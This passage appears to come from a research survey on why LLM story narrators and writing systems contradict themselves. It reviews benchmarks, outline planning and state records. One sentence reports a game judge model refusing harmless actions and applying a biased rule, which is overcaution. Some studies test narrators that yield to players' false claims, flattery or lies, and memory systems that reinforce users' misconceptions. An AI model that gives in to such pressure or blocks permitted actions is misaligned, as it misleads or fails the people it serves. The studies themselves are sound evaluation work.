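Players can also say things that are false in the story. If a player falsely claims to have the key to a locked room and the narrator lets her in, the narrator may have lost track of the key, or it may have tracked the key correctly and yielded to her claim anyway. A model writing alone has no player to yield to, so only losing track can help explain the contradictions in ordinary machine-written stories.

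### One turn with a missing key

In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) built NCP-Bench to test narrators against difficult players. They turned the synopses of 100 films into game worlds. On average, each world has 15 plot steps, a ledger of 17 facts that are true at the start, and 12 commitments, which are rules the story must follow. A commitment may require a fact to stay true for a time (for example, that the player's cover as a spy is intact), one event to happen before another, or a goal to be reached eventually.

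Gemini 2.5 Flash plays an impatient, suspicious player who tries to skip ahead, and it sees only the story so far. The narrator receives the story, the current ledger, the commitments, the current plot step and the player's latest message, and replies in up to 150 words. Under its instructions, the narrator must not accept facts that the player makes up.

In one example from the study, the only key is inside the locked room and the player insists, "I already took the key yesterday." Here are four replies that a narrator might write, and how the benchmark's rules would treat them:

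| Narrator's reply | Result |
|---|---|
| You turn the key and the door swings open. | Fact conflict, because the key is inside the room |
| You reach into your pocket, but there is no key. | No conflict |
| A caretaker hears you rattling the handle and breaks the door down. | No conflict, and the ledger now lists the door as broken |
| A storm rolls in over the hills. | Player-input conflict, because the reply ignores the player |

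Gemini 2.5 Flash also audits the story. It takes new facts only from the narrator's reply, so the player's claim can't enter the ledger unless the narrator accepts it. When the audit finds a conflict, a second call to the model checks the finding. If the conflict is confirmed, the game ends. Otherwise it continues for up to 100 turns.

### How long the narrators lasted

| Narrator | Average turns | Fact conflict | Commitment conflict | Player-input conflict |
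|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.8 | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 54% | 11% |

The percentages are shares of each model's 100 games, and one reply can cause more than one kind of conflict. GPT-5.2 did best, with 42% of its games still running after 20 turns. If the risk were the same on every turn, it would have gotten about 96% of turns right, since $0.958^{20}\approx 0.42$.

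A narrator can also last longer by letting less happen. GPT-5.2 reached about 10% of the plot steps on average, while DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 15% in half as many turns. In the *Iron Man* game, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns but reached only one of the 13 plot steps. A human narrator reached all 13 in 19 turns without a conflict, so the task is possible for at least that film.

Human experts who reviewed the results of 100 games disputed only four of the fact conflicts. Still, some of the published judgments seem harsh. In the *Alien* game, the ledger lists Captain Dallas as being on the bridge, and the narrator then has him appear in a doorway: "He's not on the bridge. He's here, waiting." The audit counted this as a conflict because nothing explains how he got there, but most readers would assume he walked there.

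The example also shows that the narrator still had the fact, because its reply mentions the bridge. In all these games the prompt included the current ledger, so a fact conflict can't be explained by a detail appearing too far back in a long story. Many of these conflicts therefore count as state drift.

Some mistakes probably come from the model's knowledge of the film, which can cause them even without a pushy player or a forgotten fact. In the *Raiders of the Lost Ark* game, the narrator used the line "why'd it have to be snakes?" long before the scene where it belongs. In the *Toy Story* game, it named Buzz Lightyear before any of the toys had heard of him.

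### Giving in to the player

Ma, Yan and colleagues suggest that models fail both because they have no explicit way to track state and because they tend to accommodate the player. They didn't measure the two causes separately, but one experiment gives a rough idea of how much each matters. It tested GPT-4o-mini with both the difficult player and a cooperative one who follows the story.

| | Difficult player | Cooperative player |
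|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 22.2 | 46.1 |
| Games with a fact conflict | 60% | 56% |
| Games with a commitment conflict | 26% | 9% |
| Fact conflicts per 100 turns | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The researchers conclude that the task is hard whatever the player intends. But the similar percentages in the second row don't account for the cooperative games having twice as many turns in which the narrator could make a mistake. Per turn, fact conflicts were less than half as common with the cooperative player (last row).

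So yielding could explain up to about half of the fact conflicts that the difficult player produced. The true share is probably smaller, because a player who blows up the ship or interrogates the wrong person also gives the narrator more unusual changes to track.

*CriticaLLM* comes closer to testing yielding alone. In that system, a separate judge model receives the state of the room and the player's proposed action, then allows or refuses the action. Berlaimont and colleagues tried to talk the judge into allowing forbidden actions in 11 ways, including begging, flattery and lies. In one lie, the player says that a rulebook allows some chests to be opened from two squares away, including this one. The researchers used ten prompts for each approach and ran each prompt 20 times.

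The short prompt included the state, so a wrong decision could hardly come from losing track over a long game. It could come from misunderstanding the rule, so the results need comparing with those from a plain request for the same action. The judges refused most of the attempts. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, gave in much more often than Gemma 2, with 9 billion, so size alone doesn't protect against giving in. All the models tested are now old.

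A judge that refuses too many actions also spoils the game. One judge would not let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts are not physical. It also stopped a female character from exploring alone, although it allowed a male character to do so.

Software can also make it harder for the narrator to yield. *Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) describes a game master that writes its narration together with a list of proposed changes to the world. The software checks each change against the game's rules and the player's permissions before saving it. If the rules let players pick up only objects within reach, the claim about the key would fail the check. But the software doesn't check the narration, so the prose could still describe the door opening. Details outside the saved world can also drift. In one 24-turn session, a character's missing finger moved from one hand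 to the other.

A saved record can preserve a player's false claim. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems in conversations about science, medicine and morality. Models using these systems agreed with users' misconceptions up to 40% more often than when they had the conversation itself in context. The memory systems tended to store what the user had said and drop the correction. If a game master's record did the same with a false claim about the key, the narrator would accept the claim once and then repeat the error on every later turn by following the record.

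### Players who choose from a menu

In WSE-bench, the player has almost no way to mislead the narrator. Each story in *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with five characters, one of them controlled by the player. After every passage, the narrator offers three options, and a fixed schedule picks one. The narrator then decides whether the attempt succeeds, and a failed attempt doesn't count as an error. The story continues for up to 20 steps.

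The researchers varied who decides what the other four characters do. Either the narrator decided for all of them, one extra agent proposed actions for all four, or each character had its own agent. They also added or removed a planning step before each passage and a state record after it. This gave 12 designs, which they tested with 12 models on 42 openings.

Three LLM judges looked for the first contradiction in each story, and their majority verdict matched human readers in about 86% of cases. The consistency score is the share of stories still free of contradictions, averaged over the 20 steps:

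$$C=\frac{100}{20}\sum_{t=1}^{20}S(t)$$

Here $S(t)$ is the estimated share of stories with no contradiction up to step $t$. If half of them first contradicted themselves at step 11 and the rest never did, the score would be 75.

GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 99.0 across the designs. The table shows the average effect of each change on the six strongest models, in points out of 100. Richness is how much the story develops, and the last column is how much of the planned story the system produced.

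| Change | Consistency | Richness | Steps produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for the other characters | −3.2 | +9.2 | −4.1 |
| A separate agent for each character | −2.7 | +14.6 | −7.5 |
| Planning step | −5.3 | +3.4 | −5.5 |
| State record | +0.3 | −2.4 | −14.1 |

Extra agents made the stories richer and slightly less consistent, perhaps because a story in which more happens has more facts to contradict. The state record made no clear difference to consistency. The narrator had the whole story in its context with or without the record, and no step checked new passages against the record before the story continued. Many stories also ended early because a failed update to the record stopped the run.

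These results are weak evidence about whether a record could help a model that had lost access to part of the story. They also couldn't have shown much improvement for a model that already scores 99.

In stories by the six strongest models, more than half of the first contradictions came after step 10. If the risk of a first contradiction were the same at every step, fewer than half would come that late, because some stories would already have had one or stopped. The risk therefore seems to rise as the story gets longer. Contradictions about time were the most common, at 31%, while contradictions about who knows what made up less than 1%.

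Chen, Li and colleagues also searched each contradictory story for earlier text that might have introduced the mistake. The player's chosen action was the most likely source in only 0.4% of cases for the strongest models and 3.2% for the Qwen models. A proposal from a character agent was the most likely source in 5.8% and 12.2% of cases, respectively. Most cases had no clear source. The search matched words, so it could have missed some connections, but it found no sign that players caused many of the errors.

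The benchmark also helps check whether familiar plots mislead the narrator. Some stories began with openings from well-known plays, including *Hamlet* and *A Doll's House*, and these were no less consistent than stories set in a simulated town or a historical game world. However, unlike NCP-Bench, WSE-bench doesn't penalise a narrator for bringing in something from the original play too early, unless it contradicts the new story.

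### Making a story happen in an explicit world

WorldAgent-Benchmark, described in *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has no player. The model receives a story in instalments and a simulated world with a map, people and objects. It must make the story's events happen in that world by calling software tools, and it can look up the world's current state at any time.

In one of their scenes, a courier carries a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate. The story doesn't mention the courier handing over the card, so the model has to add that step. Suppose it produces these events:

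1. The courier arrives with the card.
2. The guard opens the gate.
3. The courier gives the guard the card.

All three events have happened and the gate is open, as it should be, but the guard opened it without the card. The benchmark scores events and their order separately, using an LLM judge to decide whether each required event took place and a program to check the order. For a causal relation, every cause must end before its effect begins.

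Across eight models, the completion score, which covers events and other required items, ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. The relation score, which covers cause, timing and order, ranged from 0.51 to 0.74. Qwen-3.8-Max scored highest on both. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that organising events is harder for models than completing them.

The scores don't quite show that, because a relation also fails whenever one of its events is missing. The average completion score is about 0.74. If each event independently had that chance of being present, both events in a pair would be present 54% of the time. A model that never got the order wrong would then have a relation score of about 0.54, and the actual average is 0.58. Missing events could therefore account for most of the gap.

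The same problem affects the steepest decline in the results. The average score for causal relations fell from 0.68 in worlds with everything provided to 0.36 in worlds where the model received only a map and had to create the objects and abilities itself. An effect with two causes requires three events, so missing events lower its score the most. Scoring only the relations whose events all took place could measure how well models organise events.

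In another part of the benchmark, models predict how a world will change, and a program compares their predictions with what happens. When models had the rules but never saw the true state again, their scores fell from 0.68 to 0.44 over the run. When they saw the state after every action, their scores fell only from 0.43 to 0.39, even though they had much vaguer descriptions of the actions.

### Telling the two failures apart

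| Test | Can the player say something false? | Does the model have the current state? | What an error may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCP-Bench, difficult player | Yes | Yes, in a ledger | Yielding, or failing to use the ledger |
| NCP-Bench, cooperative player | Seldom | Yes, in a ledger | Mostly failing to use the ledger |
| *CriticaLLM* judge | Yes | Yes, in a short prompt | Yielding, or misunderstanding a rule |
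| WSE-bench | Almost never | Full story, plus a record in half the designs | Mostly losing track |
| WorldAgent-Benchmark | No player | Yes, on request | Missing a step, building the world badly or losing track |

Models still make errors when nobody is pressuring them, so yielding can't be the whole explanation. How much yielding adds to the errors is uncertain, because no test in the table varies only the player's claim.

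The locked room would make a good experiment. In one version the player says, "I try the door," and in another she says, "I already took the key yesterday, so I unlock the door." If the narrator opens the door equally often in both, it has probably lost track of the key. If it opens the door only when the player claims to have the key, the claim is causing it to do so. Researchers could also pause the game and ask a separate copy of the narrator, without the player's last message, where the key is. If the copy answers that the key is inside the room and the narrator still lets the player in, the narrator has given in to the player's claim.

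## Planning the story in advance

A model writing alone can plan the whole plot before writing the first sentence, unlike a game master, whose players can change what happens. Many writing systems therefore have the model produce an outline, then write the story from it one passage or chapter at a time.

Giving models an outline also tests whether they contradict themselves because they improvise. A model that hasn't decided where a letter will end up may move it out of the desk, then reach a scene that works only if the letter is still there. If improvisation were the main cause, a complete outline should prevent most contradictions.

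### What an outline settles

An outline might include the line "Nora hides the letter, and Ruth takes it home without knowing". This settles the main events and their order but leaves the colour of the coat and the date of Ruth's visit to whoever writes the chapter. If chapter 2 makes the coat grey, later chapters have to keep it grey, but an outline that stays fixed during the writing won't include that detail. Wan and Chen raise this objection to fixed outlines.

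Their results partly fit the objection. They compared 10,000-word stories written in one response with stories written chapter by chapter from a fixed outline and a running summary. With the outline, violations of causal logic fell from 0.88 to 0.71 per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 0.66 to 0.48 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Mismatches in appearance rose from 0.73 to 0.89 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 0.57 to 0.93 for GPT-5.6 Luna. But abandoned storylines, which an outline ought to prevent, also became slightly more common.

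The density of all reported contradictions barely changed for DeepSeek (9.29 and 9.17) and fell from 7.96 to 6.65 for GPT-5.6 Luna, so improvisation is unlikely to be the main cause. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the chapter-by-chapter writer had only a summary of the earlier chapters, which could have caused new errors. Both models also reason before they answer, so they may have planned the single-response stories too.

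### Re3 and DOC

Outlines first helped with a more basic problem, keeping a model on the same plot for more than a page or two. *Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-3 invent a setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline, then write 2,000 to 2,500 words in short passages. The system used a context of only 1,024 tokens, so the prompt for each passage combined parts of the plan with a summary of recent events and the end of the text so far. Readers judged 60.0% of these stories to have a coherent plot, compared with 45.7% when GPT-3 had only the premise and the most recent text.

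Re3 also kept a list of facts about each character, such as age and occupation, and edited passages that contradicted it. *DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) dropped this step because it was slow and had not significantly improved the stories. Instead, it used a more detailed outline, with three levels of events, and a small second model that adjusted the token probabilities to keep the text on the current point in the outline.

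Readers found DOC's plots coherent 22.5 percentage points more often than Re3's. But they compared only passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words, so they would have missed a fact that changed between the beginning and end of a story.

### Finding contradictions in the outline

An outline can contradict itself, and a story that follows it faithfully will repeat the mistake. In *FACTTRACK*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a program to find such contradictions. They tested it on outlines of 39 events, with three main events each divided into three smaller ones, and each of those divided into three more. By their rough estimate, each outline contained three to five clear contradictions.

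FactTrack handles each event in four steps:

1. **Split the event into facts.** A language model lists what is true before the event and what is true after it. If Eva buys a book and leaves the store, she is in the store before the event. Afterwards she is outside and owns the book. A fact that the event doesn't change goes on both lists.
2. **Give each fact an interval.** The outline runs from time 0 to time 1, and each event occupies part of that range. A "before" fact starts out valid at all times up to the event, and an "after" fact at all times from the event onwards. If another fact on the same list contradicts it, the program shortens the interval.
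3. **Look for contradictions.** The program compares the "after" facts of earlier events with the "before" facts of later ones.
4. **Update the world state.** If it finds no contradiction, it stores the new facts and ends the intervals of any older facts they replace.

In step 3, suppose that a "before" fact is valid from $l_1$ to $r_1$ and an "after" fact from $l_2$ to $r_2$. The program reports two conflicting facts only if

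$$l_1\le l_2\le r_1\le r_2$$

Both facts are therefore valid from the end of the earlier event until the start of the later one.

In one outline, event 2.3.1 ends with a contestant completing the final challenge and winning the contest. In event 2.3.2, a mentor helps the contestant through a difficult part of the same challenge.

| Fact | Source | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| The contestant has completed the final challenge | After event 2.3.1 | From 16/27 onwards |
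| The contestant has not yet completed the final challenge | Before event 2.3.2 | Up to 16/27 |

The two intervals meet at 16/27, where one event ends and the next begins, and they overlap slightly because the program leaves a tiny gap between events. A model trained to recognise contradictions gave a 97% probability of a conflict, and FactTrack reported the conflict. If the judges had annulled the result in an event between these two, the first fact's interval would have ended there, and the program would not have reported the mentor's help as a contradiction.

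The intervals work less well for facts that expire by themselves, such as a person laughing, than for facts that last until an event changes them, such as a letter being in a pocket. In another outline, a pet's owner laughs over old photographs and, several events later, says a tearful goodbye to the pet. FactTrack reported a contradiction because it treated the laughter as still going on.

### How well FactTrack works

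Lyu and colleagues first hired people to label the contradictions, but half an hour per outline was too short, and some of the workers used GPT-4 to do the labeling. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the whole outline and had it rate pairs of events from 1 to 5, using a single score for both contradiction and repetition.

| Source of the pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.62 |
| FactTrack with LLaMA2-7B, top 300 pairs | 2.78 |
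| GPT-4 reading the whole outline | 2.86 |
| FactTrack with GPT-4, top 300 pairs | 3.13 |

With FactTrack, a small model found contradictions about as well as GPT-4 did when reading the outline directly. But when FactTrack used GPT-4, it flagged 8,883 pairs as contradictory in 90 outlines, or about 99 per outline. Some were partial contradictions, which the researchers expected to number several dozen per outline. A writer would still have to go through a long list to find the three to five clear contradictions in each outline.

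It is also unclear how much the intervals help. In a separate comparison, treating every fact as permanently valid lowered the score from 2.39 to 2.36, which is well within the margins of error on similar scores.

Lyu and colleagues tested the whole method on documents with known contradictions. GPT-4o-mini found 6% of the contradictions when asked directly and 63% with FactTrack, but its precision fell from 89% to 53%. The researchers also had a model rewrite faulty events and thought the outlines improved, but they didn't measure whether stories written from those outlines had fewer errors.

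### An outline that changes during the writing

*Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents DOME, a method designed to account for details that emerge only during writing. DOME starts with a rough five-part outline, from exposition to resolution. When the model reaches each part, it expands that part into three detailed points that fit the story so far.

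After each passage, the model extracts facts from every sentence in the form

$$\langle \text{subject},\ \text{action},\ \text{object},\ \text{chapter}\rangle$$

so that Nora's gift in chapter 4 might become ⟨Nora, gives to Ruth, coat, 4⟩. The facts form a graph, with people and things as points and actions as the links between them. Before the next passage, DOME searches the graph for names that appear in the outline, and the model selects the most relevant facts. It then writes from these facts without seeing the earlier text.

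The graph records events, and the model has to work out the current state from them. If Paul looks for the letter in chapter 5, a search for "letter" could find that it went into the desk and then the coat pocket. The fact about Ruth mentions only the coat, so the search could miss that fact.

Wang, Hu and colleagues tested DOME on 20 premises with Qwen1.5-72B. They measured the share of extracted facts that conflict with others.

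| System | Average words | Conflicting facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B writing directly | 496 | 0.66% |
| Re3 | 3,802 | 0.77% |
| DOC | 3,905 | 1.21% |
| DOME | 7,114 | 0.56% |
| DOME without the graph | 6,511 | 4.52% |

Wang and colleagues report that the graph reduces conflicts by 87.6%, based on the last two rows. But without the graph, the model could look back over at most two rounds of its conversation, so this mostly shows that some memory is better than almost none. DOME reduced conflicts by 15% compared with direct writing, which produced stories only a fourteenth as long.

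The measure may also favour DOME. The same model wrote the story, extracted the facts and judged the conflicts, and a detail it failed to extract could not count as a conflict. However, human readers ranked DOME first of the five systems they compared on all five criteria, including coherence.

### DOME against direct writing by newer models

Later tests with newer models, which can write 10,000 words in one response, were less favourable to planning. The table gives Wan and Chen's results in contradictions per 10,000 words, counting every instance.

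| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, direct | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DOME | GPT-5.6 Luna, direct | GPT-5.6 Luna, DOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 9.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Confused names | 0.47 | 1.57 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Memory contradictions | 1.10 | 2.17 | 0.82 | 1.65 |
| Style shifts | 0.25 | 1.67 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Quantitative mismatches | 1.56 | 1.02 | 1.55 | 0.95 |

DOME's stories also scored lower for writing quality than stories written directly. The scores were 4.9 and 8.7 out of 10 with DeepSeek, and 7.0 and 9.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Wan and Chen ran DOME on only 20 prompts, compared with 100 for direct writing, but the gaps are large.

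Li, Yang and colleagues got mixed results when they tested their own writing system, ConWriter. They used the same 20 prompts for both methods. Each cell gives the density for direct writing, then for DOME.

| Minimum length in words | Qwen3.5-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.17, 0.85 | 1.07, 0.70 | 0, 0.13 |
| 6,000 | 0.41, 0.47 | 0.64, 0.36 | 0.25, 0.15 |
| 12,000 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.66, 0.74 | 0.08, 0.04 |

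DOME did better in five of the nine comparisons and worse in the other four. Most of the differences come from a few errors. The largest difference, for Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, is between about one reported error and six.

Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that a strong model already plans and remembers well, so a loosely controlled outline and memory can interfere. The types of error in Wan and Chen's results suggest a more specific reason. A model writing directly has the whole story in its context and can look up a character's name or match the tone of an earlier scene. With DOME, it has to rely on a selection of short facts, which would explain why it did so much worse on names, memories and style. DOME's original tests could not compare its stories with stories of similar length written without it, because Qwen1.5-72B wrote only about 500 words by itself.

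The extracted facts can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues describe adverbs and modifiers as unimportant information that a graph can leave out, but removing "nearly" from "Nora nearly burned the letter" changes what happened. If the model records that Nora burned the letter, a later passage that follows this record will contradict the story.

The two later studies can't have run DOME in the same way. Wan and Chen recorded about 3,500 model calls per story, at a cost of $0.76, compared with $0.02 for direct writing. Li, Yang and colleagues recorded about 32 calls with the same DeepSeek model. Wang and colleagues, who developed DOME, reported about 200 calls and four hours for a 7,000-word story. Some of DOME's poor results may come from how later researchers adapted it.

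Other outline systems also have trouble beating a model that writes directly. *STORYTELLER* (2025) describes a system that checks each planned event against a graph of characters and objects. In its tests, GPT-4o judged stories against its own directly written ones, which scored 50 by definition. An updated version of DOC scored 49.7 for coherence, even though it also used GPT-4o to write. The new system scored 72.8, or 67.8 without its graph. A nine-billion-parameter model trained to write long texts scored 68.3 with no separate planning system. These scores reflect the judge's preferences, so they don't show which stories had the fewest contradictions.

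### Training for length and for planning

Training can teach a model to write long texts or plan them itself. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates texts, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce texts like the high-scoring ones. The scores reward suitable length, good writing and consistent formatting, but they don't directly measure whether details of the story, such as a character's eye color, stay consistent.

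The training produced very long stories, but the model's error density on ConStory-Bench was higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. *LongWriter-Zero* also reports better coherence, based on writing benchmarks and human evaluations. To find out whether the training reduced contradictions, researchers would need to compare error density before and after training in stories of the same length.

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a model to plan the next chapter of a real book. The model receives information about the book, including a summary of the earlier chapters, character sheets, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. The reward depends on how much the plan helps a second, unchanged copy of the model predict the chapter that the human author wrote.

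The measure of prediction is perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the text more likely. For a chapter of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$,

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A plan that contradicts the earlier chapters should usually help less than one that fits them, so the reward could encourage consistency. But any one fact has only a small effect. Suppose the real chapter has 3,000 tokens, and knowing where the letter is makes five of them ten times as likely. Perplexity would then fall by only about 0.4%. Predicting the subject of a long conversation could raise a plan's reward much more.

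Consistency can also be part of the reward. Wan and Chen tried this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model running in NstAgent, their writing system. A quarter of the reward depended on whether a new chapter agreed with the earlier ones, a quarter on writing quality, and half on whether the model correctly updated its record of the story. Chapters of the wrong length received no reward.

After 48 training steps, instance density had fallen from 15.6 to 12.1, and writing quality had risen from 4.8 to 5.2 out of 10. This is direct evidence that training can reduce contradictions, but it comes from one training run and 20 prompts, and density rose to 16.8 in the first 16 steps before it fell. The models that scored the stories during training and at the end were both from the DeepSeek family, so the small model may partly have learned to write in a way those judges prefer.

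## Keeping a record of the story while writing

A writing system has three ways to carry details missing from the outline into later chapters. It can give the model the earlier text to reread, have the model rewrite a running summary after each chapter, or keep a state record, which is a list of what is currently true in the story that the model updates as the story moves on.

Earlier text is exact but often out of date. A summary is shorter and more current, but the model may drop or alter a detail with each rewrite. A state record separates facts into entries that the model can change one at a time, but it contains only the facts the model entered.

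### How NstAgent works

Wan and Chen built NstAgent around a state record. The model first plans the story and fixes an outline, with 10 chapters for a 10,000-word story and 40 for a 100,000-word novel. It then goes through the same steps for every chapter:

1. **Read the record.** The prompt contains the user's request, the whole outline and the current record, but no text from earlier chapters.
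2. **Look things up.** The model may open earlier chapters up to three times and run up to five keyword searches, each of which returns up to eight short passages.
3. **Write the chapter.** Software counts the words and rejects a chapter that is more than 20% too long or too short.
4. **Correct mistakes.** The model may replace a few exact passages, in this chapter or an earlier one, to fix contradictions.
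5. **Update the record.** The model submits all its changes to the record at once.

The record has three parts. Character states give each person's location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. Past events are things that have happened, may matter later and aren't already in the outline. Future requirements are promises that the story has made to the reader, such as a clue that still needs an explanation. If $C$, $P$ and $F$ stand for these parts, the update after chapter $t$ is

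$$C_t=C_{t-1}\triangleleft\Delta C,\qquad P_t=P_{t-1}\cup\Delta P,\qquad F_t=(F_{t-1}\cup F_{\text{new}})\setminus F_{\text{met}}$$

The symbol $\triangleleft$ means that a new description of a character replaces the old one. Past events are never removed, while a requirement is removed once the story has met it. For one finished novel of 110,700 words, the record was about 18,500 words long and held 17 characters, 153 past events and six open requirements.

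### One update to the record

In the story of Nora's letter, suppose that chapter 1 ends with Paul going upstairs to pack, and that chapter 2 covers the gift of the coat to Ruth. A good update after chapter 2 would make these changes:

| Entry | After chapter 1 | After chapter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | At home in the grey coat. Knows that the letter is in its pocket. | At home without the coat. Knows that Ruth has the coat and the letter. |
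| Paul | Upstairs, packing. Knows that the letter is in Nora's coat. | Upstairs, packing. Still believes that Nora has the coat and the letter. |
| Ruth | No entry | At her own house with the coat. Has the letter but doesn't know it. |
| Past events | Nora moved the letter from the desk to her coat while Paul watched. | Added: Nora gave Ruth the coat while Paul was upstairs. |
| Future requirements | Someone must read the letter. | Added: Paul must find out that the letter has gone. |

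Even with a record, the model has to track state, because it still has to infer that the letter went with the coat. But it can do this in a separate step just after the chapter, when it has the scene in its context and no prose to write. If it gets the inference right, it can use the answer directly in later chapters. If it enters only the coat, it will have to infer where the letter is in chapter 20, with much less information.

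NstAgent also has no entries for objects. While the letter was in the desk, NstAgent could record its location only in a past event or in the descriptions of what Nora and Paul knew.

### Results from 10,000 to 100,000 words

Wan and Chen compared NstAgent with a system that used the same outlines but rewrote a summary after each chapter and wrote the next chapter from it. Each system received 100 prompts, or 50 for the longest stories. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words, which the judge counted in roughly the last 10,000 words of each story.

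| Length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NstAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NstAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two systems tie at 10,000 words, and NstAgent is ahead at every greater length. A strong model can apparently fit what matters in a 10,000-word story into a summary. NstAgent's advantage at 100,000 words is less certain when measured by subtype density. It scores 4.9 and the summary 5.8, but the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

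In one of the 100,000-word novels, a summary changed a character's birth year. The novel is about a videotape that implants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so birth dates are important. In the version written from summaries, Dr Vale says she was born in 1961. A later summary puts her birth at "approximately 1963", and near the end of the novel her birth date is given as 6 February 1963. The summary had grown to more than 4,000 words, so lack of space can't explain the change. In NstAgent's version, the entry for Vale kept her birth year as 1969 from one update to the next.

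In another pair of stories, a magic stone sings whenever it meets one of six chosen heroes. The summary described the singing as humming, and a later chapter had the stone sing for the first time. NstAgent had listed each occasion as a separate event.

Wan and Chen picked these examples, but the overall counts show a similar pattern. DeepSeek's longest novels had 0.75 confused names per 10,000 words with a summary and 0.19 with NstAgent. Memory contradictions fell from 2.09 to 1.05, and mismatched quantities fell less, from 1.72 to 1.38.

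### Removing the record or the lookups

NstAgent can look up the earlier text as well as its record, so the results above don't show which of the two helps. Wan and Chen therefore had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 20,000-word stories without one, then without the other. The table groups their 19 subtypes by what the writer failed to do, as before.

| What the writer failed to do | Record and lookups | Lookups only | Record only | Summary |
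|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed fact | 3.81 | 3.78 | 4.05 | 4.59 |
| Keep time and distance consistent | 1.61 | 1.60 | 2.10 | 1.86 |
| Track who knows what | 1.13 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 1.71 |
| Update a changed fact | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Fulfil a promise to the reader | 0.69 | 1.07 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Not a state error | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| **All contradictions** | **8.35** | **9.40** | **9.79** | **10.92** |

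The last two columns give the fairest comparison between a record and a summary, because neither system could look anything up. The record alone was better than the summary by 1.13, less than half of the full system's lead over the summary. Lookups alone did about as well as the record alone, partly because the model used them more when it had no record, opening or searching earlier chapters 53 times per story instead of 31.

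For a model that could look things up, the record made no difference to contradictions about fixed facts or about time and distance. It helped almost entirely with what characters know, what they have promised and which facts have changed. This makes sense because a search can find the sentence that gives Dorian's eye colour, but there may be no sentence that states what Paul now believes about the letter. The model has to work that out from several events, and a record can save the result.

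Wan and Chen tested only the totals for statistical significance, so the rows are less reliable. The benefit for changed facts is also small, and it comes entirely from fewer errors of cause and effect. Cases of a person or thing being in two places at once were equally common with and without the record.

### Comparison with rereading everything

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* tested a model that rereads the complete story before each chapter, a setup Wan and Chen did not test. The stories were about 9,000 words long, and GPT-5 wrote them in instalments. The study also tested NarraWorld, a record that keeps facts about the world separate from what each character believes.

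| What GPT-5 could use | Error density |
|---|---|
| Outline, running summary and previous passage | 1.350 |
| The same, plus Graphiti, a general-purpose memory system | 0.385 |
| The same, plus NarraWorld | 0.185 |
| The complete story so far | 0.200 |

Human readers who checked a sample found a density of 0.095 with NarraWorld, the best record, almost the same as with the complete story it replaced. The other memory systems in the study did worse than the full text, and one scored 1.215, hardly better than having no memory system.

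These stories were short, and a record might do better than rereading in a novel. But rereading a whole novel is no longer impractical. For 40 chapters of 2,500 words, a model that read everything so far before starting each chapter would read

$$2{,}500\times(0+1+2+\dots+39)=1{,}950{,}000\text{ words}$$

or about 2.6 million tokens. The last chapter would need about 130,000 tokens of context, which fits easily into a window of a million. NstAgent used 7.5 million input tokens for a novel of this length, because it sends the outline and record to the model again at every step. Testing both methods on the same novels would show whether the record does more than make up for text that the model can't see.

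### Recording who knows what

When NarraWorld adds an event to its record, a model also determines which characters saw it, heard about it or could infer it. Paul would therefore keep his old belief about the letter, whereas a system that recorded only the facts might have him go straight to Ruth.

The instructions for this step warn against several easy mistakes. A character who takes part in an event may not know everything about it. If one character tells another that a lamp works, the statement may be false, and the listener may not believe it. In a separate test with 14-chapter stories, removing the record of beliefs lowered an LLM judge's quality score from 90.2 to 86.0 out of 100. That score covers style and plot as well as consistency, so it doesn't show how many errors about characters' knowledge the record prevented.

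*Narrative World Model* (Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues, 2026) describes a record with still more kinds of entry. It lists what each character knows and doesn't know, who owns each object, and where each object is. It also records when an event happens separately from when the reader learns of it. Each entry applies to a range of chapters, so adding a new location for the letter doesn't erase the old one. That would help when the model writes a flashback and needs the letter's earlier location.

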